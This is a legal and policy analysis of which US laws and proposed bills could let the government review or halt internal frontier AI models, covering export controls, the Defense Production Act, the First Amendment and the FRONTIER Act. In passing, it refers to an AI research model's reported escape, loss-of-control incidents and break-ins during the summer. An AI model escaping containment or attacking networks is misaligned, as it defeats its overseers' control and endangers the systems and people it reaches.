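The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Section 705 lets the president demand reports from any person, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony when this helps to carry out the act. This authority expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the military. The Biden administration used the act to survey AI developers, and no court ruled on that use before President Trump ended it.

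Another president could probably require reports on internal models in the same way. The military buys AI from several frontier developers, so asking what they are building and how well they protect it looks like an ordinary study of suppliers. The link to military supply is weaker for a company such as Safe Superintelligence, which sells nothing. But the act covers "any person," and a possible future supplier is still part of the country's industrial capacity.

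Requiring access to a model is harder to justify. Officials could argue that a model on a company's servers is property they may inspect, though weeks of hacking tests go well beyond looking at a company's books. They could also use Title I of the act, which lets the government make a company accept a defense order and fill it before other customers' orders. The National Security Agency might use it to buy access to a model. The Commerce Department's rules normally let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, which might include an undisclosed model, but the department can require the company to accept the order anyway. Officials would also have to know that the model existed before they could order access to it.

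The Defense Production Act does not let officials forbid a company to train a model on its own chips. Title I does let the president allocate materials and facilities, so an administration could try to divert chips from a training run to military work. A court would probably be skeptical if the real purpose was to stop the model. Most of the act also expires unless Congress renews it, so it is poorly suited to a permanent review system.

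### Export controls

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its "deemed export" rule. Under that rule, a company that reveals controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's country. Permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

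The rule fits a developer's staff better than its customers, because a foreign researcher who handles the weights or training code receives the technology itself, while a customer receives only the model's answers. Rasser calls the law on this point unsettled and cites a Harvard Law Review analysis, according to which the software never leaves the country when a foreigner uses a model on American servers.

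The government can reply that some of a model's answers, such as working code for breaking into a network, are themselves dangerous technology. That is a reasonable argument for controlling those answers, but a much weaker one for cutting off every foreign user from the model, as the June directive did.

Commerce can impose a license requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, without publishing a rule. HSF Kramer notes that Commerce sent Nvidia such letters in 2025 about exports to China, and sees the department using them more often. The letter to Anthropic has never been officially published. Rasser quotes Anthropic as saying the letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern."

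Such letters are hard to fight in court because the 2018 act exempts Commerce's decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge an agency. A challenger has to show that Commerce went beyond its powers altogether or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, brought such a challenge on 23 June. According to Rasser, it argued that no existing statute could authorize the directive. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never have to rule on that argument.

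The Commerce Department could use export controls to review development by requiring a license before foreign staff work on any model above a certain level. The company would have to describe the model to get the license, and Commerce could make testing a condition. Since many AI researchers are foreign, a refusal could seriously delay a project. This comes closer than any other existing power to requiring approval for development, and it would apply even to a model the company never meant to release. But a company could avoid the requirement by giving the work only to citizens and permanent residents, who are just as able to misuse a model or lose control of it.

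Commerce has tried a general rule before. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, just before most of it was due to take effect.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 applies when the president declares an emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad. The president may then block or regulate dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest, and demand information about those dealings. Chinese theft of American models could count as such a threat. But when an American company trains a model for its own staff, it is hard to identify a foreign interest in the property. The government could point to foreign investors'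 stakes in several leading developers, though a court might doubt that a small stake makes every training run a foreign transaction.

The law is better suited to requiring reports about foreigners. In January 2024 Commerce proposed using it to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large AI models on the companies' computers. The rule would have given officials notice of some training runs, but not of those at OpenAI or Anthropic.

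The act's Berman Amendment also excludes "informational materials," such as books, films and news. In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on it to block the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. According to Rasser, Legion argues that the amendment also protects Anthropic's models. The government could answer that a model that can carry out a cyberattack is a tool as well as a source of information, and that the exclusion doesn't protect some items already under export controls.

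### Government contracts

The government can set terms for what it buys, so it could refuse to buy AI from any company that didn't report its internal models, admit testers or wait for a review before using a new model widely. According to HSF Kramer, the government has proposed contract terms that would give it broad freedom to use the AI tools it buys, though these were still a proposal in June.

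Courts expect such terms to relate to the purchase. Several federal appeals courts stopped the Biden administration from requiring contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19, because they thought the rule exceeded the president's power to make government purchasing efficient. In a 2013 case about grants, the Supreme Court also held that the government may not use its money to control what recipients say outside the program it funds.

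As a buyer, the government has a legitimate interest in whether a supplier's experimental models could escape and attack government networks. That interest would justify asking about the supplier's test environments and security, and probably inspecting them. A veto over a model the government never planned to buy would be harder to justify.

A company can also turn the contract down, and the government can punish it for doing so only within limits. A federal court, for example, set aside the Department of War's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk.

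### What section 3(c) of the June order prevents

The disclaimer in section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409 prevents agencies from citing section 3 as authority to require a license to develop or release a model. This limits the government less than it appears to, because a president can't create a licensing system by executive order without some power from Congress or the Constitution.

The disclaimer leaves Congress free to pass a licensing law and Commerce free to use export controls. Compulsory reports or testing also seem compatible with it, as long as the company may continue its work whatever the testers find. The second option in AFPI's July paper, compulsory submission of new models, could therefore comply with section 3(c), but the president would need a different law to enforce it.

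The section might still help a company in court. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that the Food and Drug Administration could not regulate tobacco, partly because the agency had for decades denied having that power. A developer facing a license requirement could use the June order to make a similar argument, though the government would reply that the disclaimer concerns only one section of one order.

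Officials may also obtain review without formally requiring it. Conner describes the current arrangement as a "de facto" licensing system. Ropes & Gray expects voluntary schemes with many participants to become a standard that others must meet, and warns of pressure on companies that stay out. A company can sue officials who threaten it in order to suppress speech, even if they never issued an order. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 2024 in a case about New York's pressure on insurers that worked with the National Rifle Association. But a developer would have to prove the threat, persuade a court that its model is speech, and be willing to antagonize the administration.

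### The First Amendment

American courts are very suspicious of prior restraints, which are orders that block speech before it happens. The case closest to AI is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the government said he needed an export license.

A district judge ruled in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed in 1999. It struck down the licensing rules because they gave officials too much discretion, set no firm deadline and did not provide adequate court review. The full court then agreed to rehear the case, which withdrew the panel's opinion, and the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. The panel's opinion is therefore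 not binding, though lawyers still cite its reasoning.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how such cases would apply to a system in which developers need approval for training or release. It concludes that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. It reads *Bernstein* as rejecting the idea that object code, the form a machine runs, is speech, but the panel left that question open because the program at issue, Snuffle, was source code. The paper's view of weights is a plausible prediction, but no court has settled the question.

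A later case helps the government more. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A review that tests whether a model can break into a network would likewise target what the model does, but a review of the political opinions in its output would be much harder to defend.

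Even if courts decide that models are speech, Mark and Scher think an approval system could survive as an administrative prior restraint. The Supreme Court set the conditions for such restraints in a 1965 film censorship case. The censor must decide quickly, a court must be able to review the decision promptly, and the censor must prove that the restriction is justified. The June export letter met none of these conditions, so it would probably fail if a court applied them.

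Mark and Scher are less confident about classifying AI research. A court would probably treat an order not to publish a scientific finding as a classic prior restraint. The government would then have to show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable danger, which is hard to prove about a training method whose effects nobody can predict.

The constitutional risk also depends on the stage of review. Blocking a release prevents the company from reaching its audience, but merely testing a model that its staff already use does not stop anyone from saying or publishing anything. Access during development may therefore be easier to defend than a veto at release. A ban on training would be harder to defend, because courts protect creating speech as well as distributing it, and writing the training code is the part of the work most likely to count as speech.

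A duty to report raises a different problem, because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. Companies routinely file confidential factual reports with agencies, and a report on an internal model would be similar. Requiring public reports is legally riskier. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to publish how they handle hate speech and misinformation. A developer could raise the same objection to publishing its opinion of the catastrophes its models might cause.

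### The major questions doctrine

When an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance, the Supreme Court expects it to show clear permission from Congress. This major questions doctrine is the most serious obstacle to requiring approval under existing law. Requiring a license to train frontier models would give an agency control over one of the country's largest industries, and none of the laws above mentions AI models. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass new legislation.

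Legion relies on the doctrine too. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on it when the Supreme Court ruled against President Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026, though Rasser describes it as central to that decision. The other three reached the same result by ordinary reading of the statute. The government's main reply is that courts should not apply the doctrine to national security and foreign affairs, where Congress often deliberately gives presidents broad powers. Three dissenting justices accepted a version of this argument in the tariff case, but the three who relied on the doctrine rejected the argument.

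The government could defend a notification requirement more simply. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act plainly authorizes it to require reports, and a rule like the one Commerce proposed in 2024 would burden only a few large companies. A court could uphold such a rule without deciding whether the president may control AI development.

New legislation would leave some administrative problems. Mark and Scher warn that agencies may write rules too slowly for AI. They also advise Congress to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins, since the government must follow fair procedures before taking an entitlement away. Defining this is harder for development than for release, because a company may have spent a billion dollars on a model before officials first consider it.

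### Trade secrets and inspections

A frontier developer's weights and training methods are among its most valuable trade secrets. The Supreme Court held in 1984, in a case about pesticide data, that trade secrets are property, so the government may owe compensation if it breaks a promise to keep them confidential. The decision also helps regulators, because it let the government require data from companies that knew the terms and wanted to sell their products, but a developer with no plans to sell a model has not agreed to any such terms.

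Federal employees who leak trade secrets already face criminal penalties, and the Defense Production Act separately protects confidential answers. The June order also promises safeguards for intellectual property, but Ropes & Gray notes that companies still had to negotiate the details. These protections are a good argument for confidential reports and short tests on the company's own computers.

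Two parts of AFPI's proposal raise further legal issues. If the National Security Agency used an undisclosed model to harden government networks, it would be taking a valuable product, not just inspecting it, and would probably have to pay for it. Unannounced visits by testers would raise Fourth Amendment questions. Outside a few closely regulated trades, a business can usually ask a neutral official to review an inspection demand before it faces a penalty for refusing. Congress could provide for such a review without causing much delay.

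### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, has some of the most detailed rules for internal models among bills with a published text. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July.

Under the bill, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without first filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. This requirement resembles a license, but the commerce official who receives the statement has no stated power to reject it. The statement lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts but includes no information about its models.

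The more useful duties come later. Large developers would have to send the government a summary of risks from internal use every three months, or on another agreed schedule. Any frontier developer would have to report a "critical safety incident," including loss of control of a model, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. The bill doesn't exclude a loss of control during testing. If OpenAI's research model was large enough to be covered, and its first known escape counted as a loss of control, officials would have heard about it around the end of May. The largest developers would also have to hire licensed private assessors, who would examine internal use and report at least every six months.

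The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that. Officials could raise the threshold but not lower it, even if training became more efficient. To count as a large developer, a company must also have had more than $50 million in revenue over three years. Safe Superintelligence, with less revenue than that, would avoid registration and the quarterly reports however much it spent.

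Section 8 would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, internal use or release of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." The risk must be that a single incident would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, though the secretary could renew it on new findings. Private assessors would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

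This bill would answer the major questions objection, since Congress would be granting the power explicitly. But courts could hear only constitutional claims against a provisional order until the secretary issued a final one. The June shutdown lasted less than three weeks, so under the bill it could have begun and ended before a court considered whether the evidence supported it.

The bill would also make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would limit the use of export controls, but an official could still use them by saying that the restriction was meant to address a smaller security risk.

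After the attack on Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted it to include explicit guidelines on containment, the barriers that keep a model inside its test environment. He told an audience in August that the bill already assumed private assessors would cover containment, according to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). Explicit containment rules would address the cause of the summer's break-ins more directly than a test of the finished model.

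Subramanyam hoped a committee would vote on amendments in September. Early that month, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed only the bill's introduction and referral to two committees.

The bill also concerns supporters of state regulation because it would override the main duties in California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on LessWrong, warns that a court could strike down the bill's transparency requirements but leave the ban on state laws in place. The essay proposes adding a sentence to the bill that would lift the ban if the requirements were struck down.

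### Bills that start at release or after an accident

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after a serious incident. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, sponsored it with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. A company that ignored an order could pay up to $20 million a day.

The bill would do little about undisclosed models. It applies to companies that offer the technology to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. It also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing." TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* points out that the July attack might not be covered because of this exclusion. The article also says the attack helped spur the bill, but the published draft is dated 13 July, eight days before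 OpenAI disclosed its role, so the sponsors can't have written that text in response.

Other proposals focus on release. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. It would require developers to submit powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A bill that Senator Mark Warner published in July would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board and provide for testing before public release (U.S. Senate, 2026).

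In September, Senate majority leader John Thune and Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating something stronger. Their draft would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes, and would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge a block in federal court. These terms come from *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relayed a Reuters report based mainly on Senate aides. The senators had not published a text or settled how much power the government should have. The court procedure matters a good deal because a block at release is the form of review most exposed to a First Amendment challenge.

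In July, Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that Congress had not agreed on a federal framework. By September, the chance of a safety law before the November election looked remote, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026).

### Two proposals from outside Congress

In October the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that developers disclose how much AI is contributing to the creation of new models. This would inform officials about development even when no new model is ready to test. The FRONTIER Act's disclosure statement does not require this information. A confidential report of this kind would probably raise few constitutional problems, though developers consider the details commercially sensitive and have trouble measuring them. The group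 also proposed letting the government seek a court order to halt development. This is easier to defend than a letter from an agency, because a judge would hear the evidence before the company had to stop.

Rasser, who works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, wants Congress to create a body that can evaluate models and, separately, to write a narrow legal power to act on the findings. Without that power, officials would resort to unsuitable tools such as export controls. If they had the power but no credible evaluator, they could act on an unchecked claim, such as a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary.

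The new agency, built around CAISI, would review models for 30 days before release. In an emergency, it would have 72 hours to check a specific claim and could then order a temporary remedy in proportion to the danger. A narrow flaw might require only a patch and monitoring. The government would have to publish its reasons within 30 days or let the order lapse, and courts could review the order.

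Rasser's proposal separates the legal powers more clearly than the institutions that would hold them. The same agency would evaluate the model and issue the order. Although outside evaluators would check its findings, the agency would still have some reason to defend its mistakes. The FRONTIER Act separates the roles further by having private assessors evaluate the model and the commerce secretary make the decision. But it also lets the secretary issue a provisional order without a technical assessment, which is the kind of unchecked decision Rasser wants to prevent.
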